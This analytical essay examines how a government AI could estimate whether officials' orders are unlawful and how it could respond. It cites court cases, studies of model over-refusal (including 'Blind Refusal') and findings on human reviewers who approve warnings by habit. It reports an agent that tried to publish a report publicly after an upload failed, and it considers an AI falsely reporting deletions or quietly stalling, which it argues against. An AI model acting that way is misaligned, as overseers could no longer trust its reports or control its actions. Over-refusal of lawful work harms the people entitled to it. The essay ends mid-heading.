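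Some cumulative harms are visible only when orders are tracked by person. If one office stops a woman's benefit, another stops her housing support and a third cancels her bus pass, each order affects one person and looks modest. Detecting the combination requires linking her files across all three offices, which many privacy laws restrict for good reason. A less intrusive option is a notice before each stop, which could invite her to report other recent decisions. Any count also misses orders that never pass through the system, so an official who knows the limit can avoid it by sending half the batches to human clerks.

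## Judging whether an order is lawful

Sorting puts order D, which would stop 50,000 benefits overnight, in the strictest tier whether or not it is lawful. To go beyond sorting, the system needs to estimate p, the probability that the order is unlawful. It can start with how often orders of that kind have turned out to be unlawful, then update that rate by Bayes' rule as it learns more about this one.

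An order is lawful only if the sender is the right official, a law grants the power to issue it, the office has taken the steps the law requires, and no statute or court order forbids the action. Strong evidence that one condition is met can't make up for a failure on another. For example, an order that certainly came from the director is still unlawful if a judge banned the action last week.

Small doubts also add up. If the system is 98% sure of each of the four conditions, and the doubts are independent, it should be only about 92% sure that all four hold, so p is about 8%. Averaging the four confidence levels would wrongly put p at 2%.

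### From the sender to the legal opinion

A login shows only that somebody used an account. The system also needs to know whether the account's owner still holds the post, and whether the post carries the power to give the order. It can look up both in personnel and delegation records within seconds, but those records can be wrong about the appointment itself. Just Security, a website on law and national security, tracks American court cases in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025). One is the case against James Comey, in which a judge doubted the attorney general's claim to have ratified the role of Lindsey Halligan, an interim federal prosecutor.

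The system should next check the legal power that the order cites, using the text from an official source because the citation may be wrong or invented. Federal judges have found that the government filed AI-generated statements citing case law that doesn't exist, according to Salon's *Judges call out Trump DOJ for “unlawful,” “unethical” and “unseemly” conduct* (2026), which republished an investigation by ProPublica.

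An order may cite a real statute that does not apply to the situation. American law lets the president take command of the National Guard when he cannot enforce the law with "regular forces". Davis Vanguard's *Cato Institute* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 the Supreme Court left in place a block on a deployment to Chicago, after focusing on the meaning of "regular forces". Order D might likewise cite a real power to stop benefits "on reasonable suspicion of fraud". The system would then have to find out what counts as reasonable suspicion and whether the agency has it for these 50,000 people.

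Courts normally presume that officials took the steps the law requires. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* quotes an old Supreme Court formula under which an official act that depends on earlier acts is evidence that those acts took place. For a government AI judging whether an order is lawful, this is close to circular, because an order to stop benefits would count as evidence that the agency had sent the required notices. A system with access to the files can look for evidence of each step, such as the dispatch record for the notices.

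The same article describes a case in which the presumption failed on this point. The Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, gave confidential data to the cost-cutting US DOGE Service in 2025. The government relied partly on the presumption, but the court called the disclosure "a gross departure from its obligations under the Privacy Act".

A court order that is in force and covers the action settles whether that action is lawful, but an AI system may have difficulty obtaining the order. When Judge Sunshine Sykes ruled against a policy of holding immigrants without bond, a senior Justice Department official insisted that the ruling wasn't binding, and the detentions continued, according to an Associated Press investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power* (2026). An agency that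 takes this view of a ruling is unlikely to load it into its own AI system, so the system should receive court orders directly from the courts.

The AI system also has to compare orders with court rulings by substance rather than just by wording. Just Security's study lists a case in which a judge found that the federal disaster agency had covertly continued a forbidden funding freeze under another name. A search for the word "freeze" would have missed it. Rulings also change, so a month-old copy of them may omit a new injunction or include one that a higher court has since suspended.

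A legal opinion can bear on all four conditions, but its value depends on how readily its author refuses to approve unlawful orders. Suppose p, the probability that an order is unlawful, is 10%, and an in-house lawyer approves 95% of lawful orders and 80% of unlawful ones. Her approval lowers p only to 8.6%. If an outside lawyer approves 90% of lawful orders and 10% of unlawful ones, his approval lowers p to 1.2%. The in-house lawyer's refusal is much more informative than her approval, because it raises p to about 31%. An agency's system should therefore notice when an order that would normally carry her signature arrives without it.

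### When an office vouches for itself

Officials usually send a grave order with several supporting papers. Suppose order C, the permanent deletion of case records, comes with a manager's sign-off, a legal memo and a compliance certificate, and each of these accompanies 90% of lawful orders and 30% of unlawful ones. Each paper is then three times as likely to accompany a lawful order as an unlawful one. If the papers are independent, all three together are 27 times as likely, and p, the probability that the order is unlawful, falls from 10% to 0.4%.

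If one director can obtain all three documents with a phone call, they appear together or not at all, so they are no stronger evidence than one document and p falls only to 3.6%. With a threshold of 1%, the system would delete the records under the first calculation but not under the second. It can't determine from the documents alone which calculation is right, so it has to know who works for whom.

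The Justice Department gave a clear example in November 2026, when it asked the Supreme Court to make California set aside the mail-in ballots of 20,000 alleged noncitizens. According to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Waylaid by Amazing Series of Court Setbacks on Election Eve*, a commentary hostile to the administration, the solicitor general told the Court only that he "understood" from other parts of the department that the list was accurate. Earlier that day, in a separate case, a department lawyer had agreed that it was "fair to say" the list had a "high error rate". The Court denied the request without asking the other side to respond. A system that treated the solicitor general's assurance and the other offices' as separate evidence would have counted the same flawed list twice.

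Legal advice about an order can come from the same chain of command that issued it. In March 2025 Judge James Boasberg temporarily barred the government from transferring certain Venezuelan detainees to a prison in El Salvador. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry* reports that two of the most senior Justice Department officials nevertheless advised the Department of Homeland Security that it could lawfully hand the detainees over. Boasberg opened an inquiry into possible contempt of court. A divided appeals panel told him in April 2026 to end it, and the full court later reconsidered. Talking Points Memo's *Appeals Courts Slowly Awaken to Trump II Threat* predicted after the hearing that the inquiry would resume. A government AI running the transfers would have had the Justice Department's opinion on file, but would have needed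 another source for the judge's order.

A useful test for any supporting paper is whether the sender could have got it even if the order were unlawful. By that test the best evidence comes from people the sender can't promote or dismiss, from records that existed before anyone thought of the order, and from the person whom the order affects. (Ghiotto's "gloss of lawfulness", which described orders to soldiers, is what a file looks like when nothing in it passes the test.)

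Officials' public statements can also lead a court to question the presumption of regularity, the assumption that officials have acted properly. When the Department of Education laid off much of its staff, the government told a court that the purpose was greater efficiency. According to Just Security, the court compared this with officials' statements that the layoffs were meant to shut the department down, and ordered the government to produce more of its records. In a dispute over a public golf course in Washington, government lawyers said that a decaying seawall put lives at risk. The judge pointed out that people had known about the seawall since 2011, while the president had been posting about his plans for a redesigned course. Naham reports in *Golf course judge snaps as DOJ lawyer invokes 'presumption of regularity'* that the government still claimed to be "entitled" to the presumption.

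A government AI could make such comparisons, but if it reads the news to judge its orders, someone could mislead it with planted stories. Limiting it to statements it can trace to an official source would be safer.

### How reliable the government's word has been

A presumption of regularity makes sense only if officials usually tell the truth about what they did and why. American judges have recently had more reason than usual to ask whether they do. Just Security's study, first published in September 2025, sorts the judges' findings into three categories, and the totals rose with each of the first two updates.

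| Category | September 15, 2025 | October 15, 2025 | November 20, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noncompliance with court orders | 16 cases | 20 | 26 |
| Distrust of government information and representations | over 35 | over 40 | over 60 |
| "Arbitrary and capricious" conduct | 52 | 58 | 68 |

The distrust category had reached 90 cases by March 2026. The study's latest edition, *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (5th edition)* (Goodman, Watt and Morganstein-Foley, 2026), came out in October 2026. Some disputes appear in more than one category, so adding the rows would count those disputes more than once. The categories also measure different things. An agency acts arbitrarily and capriciously under administrative law if it fails to give an adequate reason for a decision, even if it is completely honest.

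The distrust category bears most directly on the presumption of regularity. It includes sworn declarations that turned out to be false, immigration officials who changed the legal basis for a detention once the detainee sued, and a commander who admitted lying. The critical judges include Mary McElroy, a Trump appointee, who rejected a Justice Department subpoena for the records of transgender children at a Rhode Island hospital after finding that prosecutors had withheld information and misrepresented facts. Among hundreds of cases in which judges criticised the department's lawyers, ProPublica found more than 40 that mentioned the presumption by name, Salon reports. The doctrine seldom came up in federal court before 2025.

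The Supreme Court moved partly in the same direction in *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The president had tried to remove a governor of the Federal Reserve, whom the law protects from removal without cause. Solicitor General John Sauer argued that courts should presume the president's reasons are genuine, and traced this practice through two centuries of cases. Justice Brett Kavanaugh worried that this would encourage presidents to search an official's past for a misstep to use as a pretext.

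Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, called the Court's review deferential but added that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are free". The Court used this phrase in 2019 when it rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, but that case concerned an agency. Justice Clarence Thomas disagreed in *Cook*, citing the *Chemical Foundation* decision, on the sale of the German patents, as requiring courts to presume both the president's reasons and the facts behind them.

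Commentators disagree about how much *Cook* changed. Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”* concludes that courts may now examine a president's motives, but concedes that the Court may only have set a high bar for removing officials of the Federal Reserve, which is unusually independent. Its title overstates the case somewhat. The later Just Security article on the presumption's erosion notes that the justices have not explicitly ruled on the presumption since January 2025 and have repeatedly let the administration's policies continue during lawsuits. The conservative law professor Adrian Vermeule also reads *Cook* as weakening the presumption, but he regrets it.

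The government rejects this whole account. A Justice Department spokesperson told ProPublica that the department stands behind "the professionalism and good faith of its attorneys", and the White House accuses district judges of making unlawful rulings. Higher courts have given the government some support. The Associated Press found at least 31 lawsuits in which district judges held that the administration was violating an order. In 15 of them, according to WTOP News' *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration’s defiance of lower court orders* (2026), a higher court allowed the underlying policy, limited what the judge could do about the violation, or both. Will Chamberlain of the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, takes this as proof that district judges overreach.

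That argument defends the government's policies better than its honesty, because an appeals court can find a policy lawful without finding that officials described it truthfully. Justice Samuel Alito made the stronger sceptical argument about the facts in the Chicago case, where he maintained that such findings are for the president to make, not a district judge. But one incident he cited was a Border Patrol shooting that the Department of Homeland Security had described as self-defence, and the department later withdrew that description.

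### Why the counts are not a rate

These figures don't give a designer a sound starting value for p. Goodman (2026), in *Milestone Crossed*, reports that opponents of the administration's policies had filed 1,000 cases by November 19, 2026. Dividing the 90 cases of distrust by that total gives 9%, but the 90 cases date from March, and neither figure has much to do with the number of orders that officials give.

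Nobody can tell from counts of litigated cases whether the rate of unlawful orders in a given class is 0.01% or 5%. People sue over orders that hurt them, look unlawful and that a lawyer is willing to contest, so lawsuits overrepresent the worst orders. Lawsuits also miss unlawful orders whose victims never learned of them or couldn't afford to sue. One case may concern a single detainee or a policy that covers millions of people. And a judge's distrust of a declaration doesn't establish that the underlying order was unlawful.

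The Associated Press figure of one in eight has the same limits. It counts violations only among lawsuits in which a court had already blocked the government, at least temporarily. That makes it some guide to how officials respond after losing in court, but not to whether a typical order to reschedule inspections is lawful.

Even a large number of cases doesn't remove the problem. Immigrants filed more than 97,000 petitions against their detention between January 2025 and November 2026. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the petitions frivolous. Vladeck, in *266. The Attorney General Jumps the Shark (Again)*, replies that they are succeeding at a remarkable rate. If he is right, that is serious evidence about the detention orders people challenge. It doesn't establish how many unchallenged orders are unlawful, because people who don't file may have weaker cases or may just have less help.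 The two very different reversal rates in *Eldridge* arose in the same way.

Someone outside the agency would have to examine a random sample of orders to get an actual rate. The court cases are more useful as a guide to warning signs. Judges repeatedly lost trust when the official explanation changed, when a sworn statement contradicted the agency's own records, or when an official had publicly given another reason. A system can look for these signs in an order that nobody has yet challenged.

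### Should trust depend on the agency or the year?

If some offices give unlawful orders more often than others, an AI system that starts with the same presumption of lawfulness for every office will trust some too much and others too little. Courts already vary the presumption of regularity, but *In Search of the Presumption of Regularity* complains that they do so without much of a rule. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that courts have questioned the government's rationales particularly when a policy is new or changed and the subject is highly political.

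The reasons for trusting an institution can also change. *Miller on the Presumption of Regularity During Regime Change* (2026), a Legal Theory Blog post, reproduces the abstract of a forthcoming article by the legal scholar Darrell Miller, who writes that President Trump has dissolved the post-Watergate barriers between the White House and the Justice Department. Those barriers were part of the reason for believing the department. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, asks whether a department without that independence deserves the presumption of regularity at all, although it acknowledges that most judges still accept the department's word.

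Any such adjustment belongs in p, not in the threshold, which depends on the losses. If an agency's record worsens, for example, the starting value of p for its orders might rise from 1% to 5%. Adjusting p in this way has smaller effects than one might fear.

- Order A, rescheduling the inspections, has a threshold of 50%, so the system still complies.
- Order C already needed a check at any p above 0.1%, so the system still checks.
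- For order B, stopping one person's benefit, the illustrative loss from wrongful compliance was 22. If a check costs 0.5, it is worthwhile once p exceeds 2.3%, so the system now checks where it used to comply.

A loss of trust in an agency therefore slows down its middling orders and leaves most of its routine work alone.

If a small audit finds two unlawful orders among 50, the raw rate is 4%, but two bad orders could be chance. A common statistical remedy is to combine the audit with prior knowledge. Suppose the designer gives the government-wide rate of 1% the weight of 200 earlier orders, two of them unlawful. The combined estimate is four in 250, or 1.6%, and it would rise further only if later audits kept finding problems. Old audits should gradually count for less, so that an agency can regain trust after it reforms. Just Security leaves open whether a future administration that keeps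 to the older norms might regain the courts' benefit of the doubt, or whether judges might keep their new habits.

The more serious objection is that an AI system that trusted one president's officials less than another's would be taking political sides, or would appear to be, and the side it trusted less would have good reason to replace it. Whoever maintained the agency scores would also have considerable power over the agencies. It seems wiser to adjust p for features of the order, such as a missing step or an explanation that has changed, and to use agency-level rates only when they come from random audits under published rules. This would make the system slower to notice when an office suddenly began issuing unlawful orders, so the low thresholds for grave orders have to compensate for that delay.

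### Reading the law or predicting the court

Suppose the facts behind order D are clear, but the statute is not. The system could read the statute and the precedents and decide for itself what the law requires, or it could predict what a court would hold. The prediction approach goes back to Oliver Wendell Holmes, the American judge who in 1897 described the law as prophecies of what the courts will do.

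Predicting how courts would rule is practical for software because it yields the probability that the threshold formula requires, and later rulings show how accurate the probabilities were. It also keeps every copy of the system from acting on a theory of the constitution that no judge shares.

But the system has to predict how a court would rule if the case came before it, ignoring whether anyone would sue, whether the judge could enforce the ruling and whether a pardon might follow. This follows from the contrast that O'Keefe and colleagues draw between law-following AI and "AI henchmen," which weigh only the consequences. Suppose an order to stop a benefit is 70% likely to be unlawful, and one claimant in 20 sues. The chance that a court ever rules against the agency is then only 3.5%. A henchman would use that figure, but a law-following system must use the 70%.

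If a government AI judges whether an order is lawful by imagining how a court would rule, the imagined court needs to know what the system knows. A real court might uphold an unlawful order because it presumed that the official had read the file. If the access log shows that nobody opened the file, a system that predicted the real court's decision would be relying on a presumption it has evidence against.

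The system must also choose which court to predict. That choice could have changed the answer in the 15 lawsuits where higher courts sided at least partly with the administration. For an order that no court has considered, it seems reasonable to predict the final ruling on the merits. But once a judge has issued an injunction, the system should follow the injunction even if it expects a reversal, because the injunction binds the agency in the meantime. If a higher court suspends the injunction, the agency is no longer bound by it, but the suspension is weaker evidence about the merits than a final ruling because it also depends on who would be harmed by waiting.

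Some government actions rarely reach a judge, because nobody has the right to sue or because courts treat the subject as political. In these cases the system has few rulings to learn from and must rely on the text of the law. The same is true of a new kind of order, and an outrageous order may well be one that no official has tried before.

The system can use both methods and treat a large gap between their estimates as a reason to check. If it estimates p at 60% from its own reading of the statute and at 5% from its prediction of how courts would rule, it may have misread the statute, or the courts may be wrong. Someone should find out which before the system deletes an archive.

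### What tests of models show so far

All of this assumes that a language model can tell which rules and orders deserve obedience, and will act on that judgement. The closest test so far gives some reason to doubt this. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) posed as users asking chatbots to help them break a rule. In some cases the rule was just and properly applied. In the rest it was defective, such as when an authority without jurisdiction had imposed it, it penalised people retroactively, or the user had a compelling reason to break it.

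An AI model generated the 1,290 cases, which covered 19 kinds of authority from national governments to landlords. Automated filters removed any in which a reasonable person might defend the defective rule. The researchers collected answers from 18 model configurations in seven families, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Another model judged whether each answer gave help the user could act on, without being told which configuration had written it. Two people checked 200 of these judgements and almost always agreed.

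The models declined to help with defective rules in 14,650 of 19,430 answers (75.4%). They helped with just rules in only 4.2% of cases, so they did make some distinction. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate, at 32.9%. They still declined in 59.6% of the cases that required no hazardous knowledge, so danger doesn't explain the refusals.

| Configuration | Helped break defective rules | Helped break just rules |
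|---|---|---|
| All 18 together | 24.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, base | 7.7% | not given separately |
| Grok 4 | 58.0% | 33.5% |

By Bayes' rule, these figures mean that when a model in this test helped, the odds that the rule was defective rose about sixfold. A refusal was almost no evidence about the rule, since models were only 1.3 times as likely to decline for a just rule as for a defective one. Grok 4 looked better on defective rules mainly because it was more permissive, and its help shifted the odds by a factor of only 1.7.

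The most worrying result for a government AI is that the models' actions did not reliably follow from their reasoning. According to the judging model, the answers engaged with the defect in 57.5% of the relevant cases, as did more than half of the refusals, though the human reviewers thought it overstated this engagement. Extra reasoning made little difference. GPT-5.4 helped with 9.7% of defective rules with its thinking mode on and 9.9% with it off. Newer models may do better, but a designer shouldn't assume that a model that correctly describes what is wrong with an order will decline to carry it out. This is another reason to have the model report a probability and a separate rule apply the threshold.

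Earlier work studied a simpler kind of over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request that resembles a harmful one, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history. Pattison and colleagues cite a test of 32 models on up to 80,000 prompts, in which models that were safer on harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). An agency that picks the model with the best safety score may therefore get one that often refuses lawful orders.

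*Blind Refusal* doesn't measure how well a model judges official orders. Its users were private people seeking to evade rules, and no official gave an order. A model that sides with authority would refuse those users but comply with orders in a government office, so the 75.4% can't be read as a rate of wrongful refusal there. The test was also about whether rules were just, and an unjust order can be lawful. Its cases were obvious and reached a chatbot in a single message with no files to search, while the hard cases for a government AI are orders that look fine until someone checks the file.

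The models also didn't have to state a probability, so the test doesn't measure calibration. In a calibrated system, for example, about 10% of the orders assigned p = 10% should prove unlawful. A suitable test would give models pairs of realistic orders that differed in one legally important fact, together with the agency's records, and ask for p each time. It would need to be large, because even if a perfectly calibrated system rated 100 orders at 10%, the number of unlawful ones could range from about 4 to 16 by chance. A panel of lawyers would also have to decide which orders were unlawful, and they would disagree about some.

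### Ten unlawful orders in 10,000

Suppose a future AI system catches 90% of unlawful orders in testing and wrongly flags only 5% of lawful ones. If an agency used it on 10,000 high-stakes orders, ten of them unlawful, the system would flag about nine unlawful orders and 500 lawful ones at those rates. These figures are invented, but a system with similar error rates would flag mostly lawful orders whenever unlawful ones are rare.

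| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful orders | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Lawful orders | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

Nine of the roughly 509 flags are correct. A flag raises p from 0.1% to about 1.8%, so a flagged order is still more than 98% likely to be lawful. Someone who refused every flagged order because they heard the system was "90% accurate" would refuse about 55 lawful orders for each unlawful one.

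The system is still worth having if a flag leads to a check. With the illustrative losses for order C (1,000 for wrongful compliance, 10 for wrongful refusal and 1 for a check that settles the matter), carrying out all 10,000 orders would have an expected loss of 10,000. Refusing the flagged orders would reduce it to about 6,000, including 1,000 for the unlawful order that the system missed. Checking the flagged orders instead would reduce it to about 1,500. Checking every order would have an expected loss of 10,000, the same as checking none, as expected when p equals K/Lc.

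To make the flags more trustworthy, the designer should reduce false alarms before missed cases. Catching all ten unlawful orders would raise the share of correct flags only to 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to 15%. A tenfold rise in the number of unlawful orders would also raise it to 15% without any improvement in the system, so a supplier's accuracy figures from one agency can't be applied to another.

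The 90% is also likely to fall once officials learn what triggers a flag. The calculation assumes that whoever handles the 509 flags examines all of them with equal care, but people may become less careful after a long run of false alarms.

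## What the system does when the evidence falls short

A system that has flagged an order can do more than obey it or refuse it. It can carry out a version that someone can undo, ask for a missing document, or bring in another person. The table lists six responses, starting with the least obstructive. (An inspector general is a watchdog who investigates misconduct inside a government body.)

| Response | What it costs | What it protects | Who must answer |
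|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the order and log it | Almost nothing if the order is lawful, the full harm if it isn't | The evidence for a later complaint | The official, to an auditor, afterwards |
| Carry out a reversible substitute | Part of the order's purpose, for a while | The chance to undo a mistake | The official, if he still wants the permanent version |
| Ask for the missing authority | A few hours or days | People affected by careless orders | The official, before anything happens |
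| Require a second approver | A colleague's time and more delay | People affected by one dishonest official | Both officials, by name |
| Refer to a lawyer, inspector general or court | Days to months | People affected by a dishonest office | Someone outside the office |
| Refuse openly | Everything a lawful order would have achieved | People the order would harm, unless someone else carries it out | The agency, for the refusal |

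### Order C under each response

Suppose a deputy director gives order C, the permanent deletion of case records, without the national archive's disposal number. Using the earlier figures, p is then about 8%. If the system deletes the records and logs the order, the expected loss is 80 on the illustrative scale. The log would help an auditor find out who gave the order, but it wouldn't restore the records.

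The system could instead move the records to a locked archive for 60 days. In the earlier example, a backup of that length cut the loss from wrongful compliance from 1,000 to 20, so the expected loss falls to 1.6. This might satisfy the deputy director if he needs the storage space, because an offline archive frees most of it. But if a privacy law requires the agency to delete the records by Friday, keeping them for two more months could be unlawful.

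The system therefore has to work out the purpose of an order before it offers a substitute. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) treats this as a separate step in a five-step model for machines that may override a person. The machine starts from its standing objectives, interprets the instruction, infers the plan behind it, and checks that plan against the objectives. If they conflict, it mediates by proposing an alternative, asking for clarification or, if necessary, overriding the instruction. In one example, a guide robot could safely take the next turn, but the route leads to a crossing that its blind handler can't manage. The robot proposes another route straight away, so the handler still reaches the destination.

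An alternative that the system invents can be worse than carrying out the original order. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post about the company's programming tool, describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Agencies would do better to approve a list of alternatives in advance.

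With the records safe in the archive, the system can ask the deputy director for the disposal number. If he sends one and the national archive confirms it, p falls to about 0.1% and the deletion can go ahead. The system should get that confirmation directly from the national archive, because asking for the number also shows a dishonest official what to forge.

If the archive doesn't issue numbers for this kind of record, the agency could require its records manager to approve the deletion as well. Her approval means little if the deputy director decides whether she keeps her job. An outside lawyer could say whether the law allows the deletion, and an inspector general could investigate whether anyone is trying to destroy evidence. A court could forbid the deletion, but usually only after someone sues. These referrals are slow, but delaying the deletion of old files does little harm.

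The system doesn't have to try the responses in sequence. If it finds a court order that forbids the deletion, p is far above 90% and the system should refuse immediately.

### Handing work back

Most of these responses return some of the work to people. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, propose that organisations decide in advance when this should happen. They use the term "algorithmic resignation" for deliberately limiting AI assistance in favour of human decision-making. The limit can range from a disclaimer to barring staff from seeing the AI's output, depending on how uncertain the system is, how expert the user is, and what the law requires. For example, a law firm might let its staff use a chatbot for internal research but not for dealing with clients.

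Bhatt and Sargeant write about AI assistance in general, not unlawful orders, but their idea suggests another mild response to order C. The system could list the files and their retention dates and leave the deletion to a person. That person shouldn't be the deputy director, because if he wants to destroy evidence, he could then do it himself. The system should send the list, along with its doubts, to somebody who doesn't work for him.

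Setting the criteria in advance also reduces the risk of bias, which O'Keefe and colleagues discuss in the workshop proceedings. A system might learn from its training data that men commit more violent crimes than women, and then refuse a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. A government AI could likewise come to distrust some officials for reasons unrelated to their orders.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

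A second approver helps only if they read the order. Evidence from software and medicine suggests that people who see frequent warnings often approve or override them by habit.

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the company also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. The testers stopped it only 13.6% of the time. They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

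An automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total to just under 90%. The results support a change Anthropic was making to its own product. The testers also had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and an official who must sign for a deletion might read more carefully than they did.

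Still, a result near this would make human review almost useless. In the earlier example, where nine of about 509 flagged orders were unlawful, perfect checks cut the expected loss from 10,000 to about 1,500. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of the nine and approved everything else, the loss would be about 9,300. Refusing every flagged order would be better, with a loss of about 6,000.

The medical evidence covers many more settings. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors can usually override the warnings. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Depending on the study, expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

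False alarms seem to be much of the problem. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that a large teaching hospital's software had rated very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them, and pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half of the alerts. An agency whose system flags hundreds of lawful orders should look for a similar cause, such as one badly written rule, before it blames its reviewers.

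One hospital tried something close to a second approver. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors who wanted to override an alert had to contact a pharmacist, who explained the danger and gave them that day's password. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. Some of those decisions were presumably sound, and the doctors at least knew the danger.

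Doctors may accept a larger share of warnings when the warnings are better chosen. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found that doctors accepted 40% of 24,849 warnings at primary-care practices that had screened out less important alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* found that they accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts based on patients' genes. That rate ranged from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care, so the same warning can work much better in one office than in another.

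These doctors were mostly reconsidering their own prescriptions, whereas a second approver reviews someone else's order. That could make the approver more critical, or more inclined to trust a colleague. An agency can find out which by occasionally sending its reviewers a fake unlawful order, much as Anthropic's researchers swapped the text of one request. The agency can also ask reviewers to approve a whole plan rather than each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to run single commands.

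Limiting the number of flags per reviewer may also help. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on self-reports, so 20 is at best a rough guide.

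A government AI shouldn't copy the way Claude Code handles repeated blocks. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. This keeps a programmer from getting stuck. In a government office, it would leave the most suspicious work to the weakest check, the official's own approval, and an official could trigger the switch by repeating a forbidden order three times.

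### If nobody answers in time

A reviewer who reads 20 flags a day would need about five weeks to read 509. Some orders will reach their deadline unread, and on a busy day these could outnumber the orders that reviewers decide. The agency has to decide beforehand what the system does with unread orders.

If the check has produced nothing by the deadline, the system must again choose between complying and refusing, and the plain threshold gives the default. For order C the threshold is about 1%, so at p = 8% the system should leave the records where they are. For order E, which would cut off a network attacking hospitals, the threshold is 50%. At p = 45% the system should look for more evidence if it can, but if nobody replies it should cut off the network.

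However, officials will learn the default. If silence counts as approval, someone with an unlawful order can send it on the evening before a public holiday. Suppose unlawful orders are twice as likely as lawful ones to arrive when nobody is there to answer. If the probability p that an order is unlawful starts at 8%, it rises to about 15% once the deadline passes without an answer.

If silence counts as refusal, a reviewer can block a lawful policy without giving a reason by not opening the file. The agency can discourage this by recording each expired order as a refusal under the reviewer's name. It can also pass unanswered orders to another reviewer. If each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of answering in time, and their absences are independent, all three will be silent only 2.7% of the time. Absences aren't independent on public holidays, so the rota needs somebody on duty then.

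Approval by silence may also be legally weak. European data-protection law restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. Bhatt and Sargeant explain that a decision still counts as solely automated if the people involved can't influence how the machine's output leads to the result. A reviewer who never saw the order doesn't seem to have had that influence, although a court might disagree.

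### Refusing in the open

When the system refuses, it should say so and then do nothing further against the official. It should state that it has not deleted the records, identify the legal condition it could not confirm, and say who can review the refusal. It should not pretend to have deleted the records, work slowly on purpose, or lock the deputy director's account.

Mirsky uses a scale of machine autonomy from zero to five to describe how much further disobedience can go. At level two, a guide dog refuses to walk into traffic. At level three, it pulls its handler away from an obstacle and briefly controls their path. At level four, a warehouse robot breaks through its fence to move explosives away from a fire, and at level five, a machine rejects its whole mission.

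A government AI that leaves the records alone is at level two. Locking the deputy director's account would resemble level three, and sending the files to a newspaper in violation of confidentiality rules would resemble level four.

Mirsky supports more machine initiative than this, but under conditions that a government office often fails to meet. She recommends starting with settings where the machine and the people share objectives, such as guide robots, before moving to areas like law enforcement. A guide dog and its handler both want to avoid the car, whereas an official who is destroying evidence wants something the public doesn't. She also wants clear limits on when a machine may act by itself, and ultimate control by human designers.

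The main reason to stop at level two is how often the system will be wrong. In the earlier example, more than 98% of flagged orders were lawful. If the system wrongly refuses an honest official's order, she loses some time and can appeal, but if it locks her account, she can't do her job and may come under suspicion.

A limited refusal is also harder to exploit. Mirsky warns that if a system can disobey instructions, someone may use that ability to get around its safeguards. For example, a fraudster could plant a forged court order that forbids the agency from stopping his payments. If refusal means only that the system doesn't act, he keeps getting paid until somebody checks with the court. If the system may also take countermeasures, he might get it to suspend the investigator.

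Deception does damage even when the order is unlawful. Suppose the system reports that it has deleted the records but secretly keeps them. The agency may then tell a lawyer that the claimant's file no longer exists. Nobody will appeal, because nobody knows that the system refused. Once people learn that it sometimes lies for good reasons, its logs lose their value as evidence, including the logs that would expose a dishonest official.

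If a government AI had a policy of quietly stalling on orders it disagreed with, every copy would follow that policy at once, and officials would have no way to tell the stalling from a technical fault. A human clerk sometimes stalls for the same reason, and people may later admire her for it, but she does so in only one office.

A full explanation of why the system flagged an order as suspicious would help a dishonest official write a more convincing one next time. The system can tell the official which condition failed and give the detailed evidence only to the reviewer. If the agency wants certain refusals to go to an inspector general, it should announce that rule in advance, so that referrals follow a procedure officials know about rather than the system privately deciding to inform on one of them.

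O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a law-following AI might respond to an unlawful request with empathy and try to calm the situation. They also expect that people's acceptance of the design as legitimate will depend partly on how well developers keep the AI from refusing too much or too little.

Doing nothing is harder to define once the system has started. Suppose it has stopped 20,000 of the 50,000 benefits in order D when it receives an injunction. It should leave the other 30,000 alone, but it needs an order or standing permission to restore the first 20,000, because that is a new action. Stopping halfway through moving a database could corrupt the files, so finishing the move may be safer. Agencies should identify safe stopping points before such a job begins.

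### When waiting does the harm

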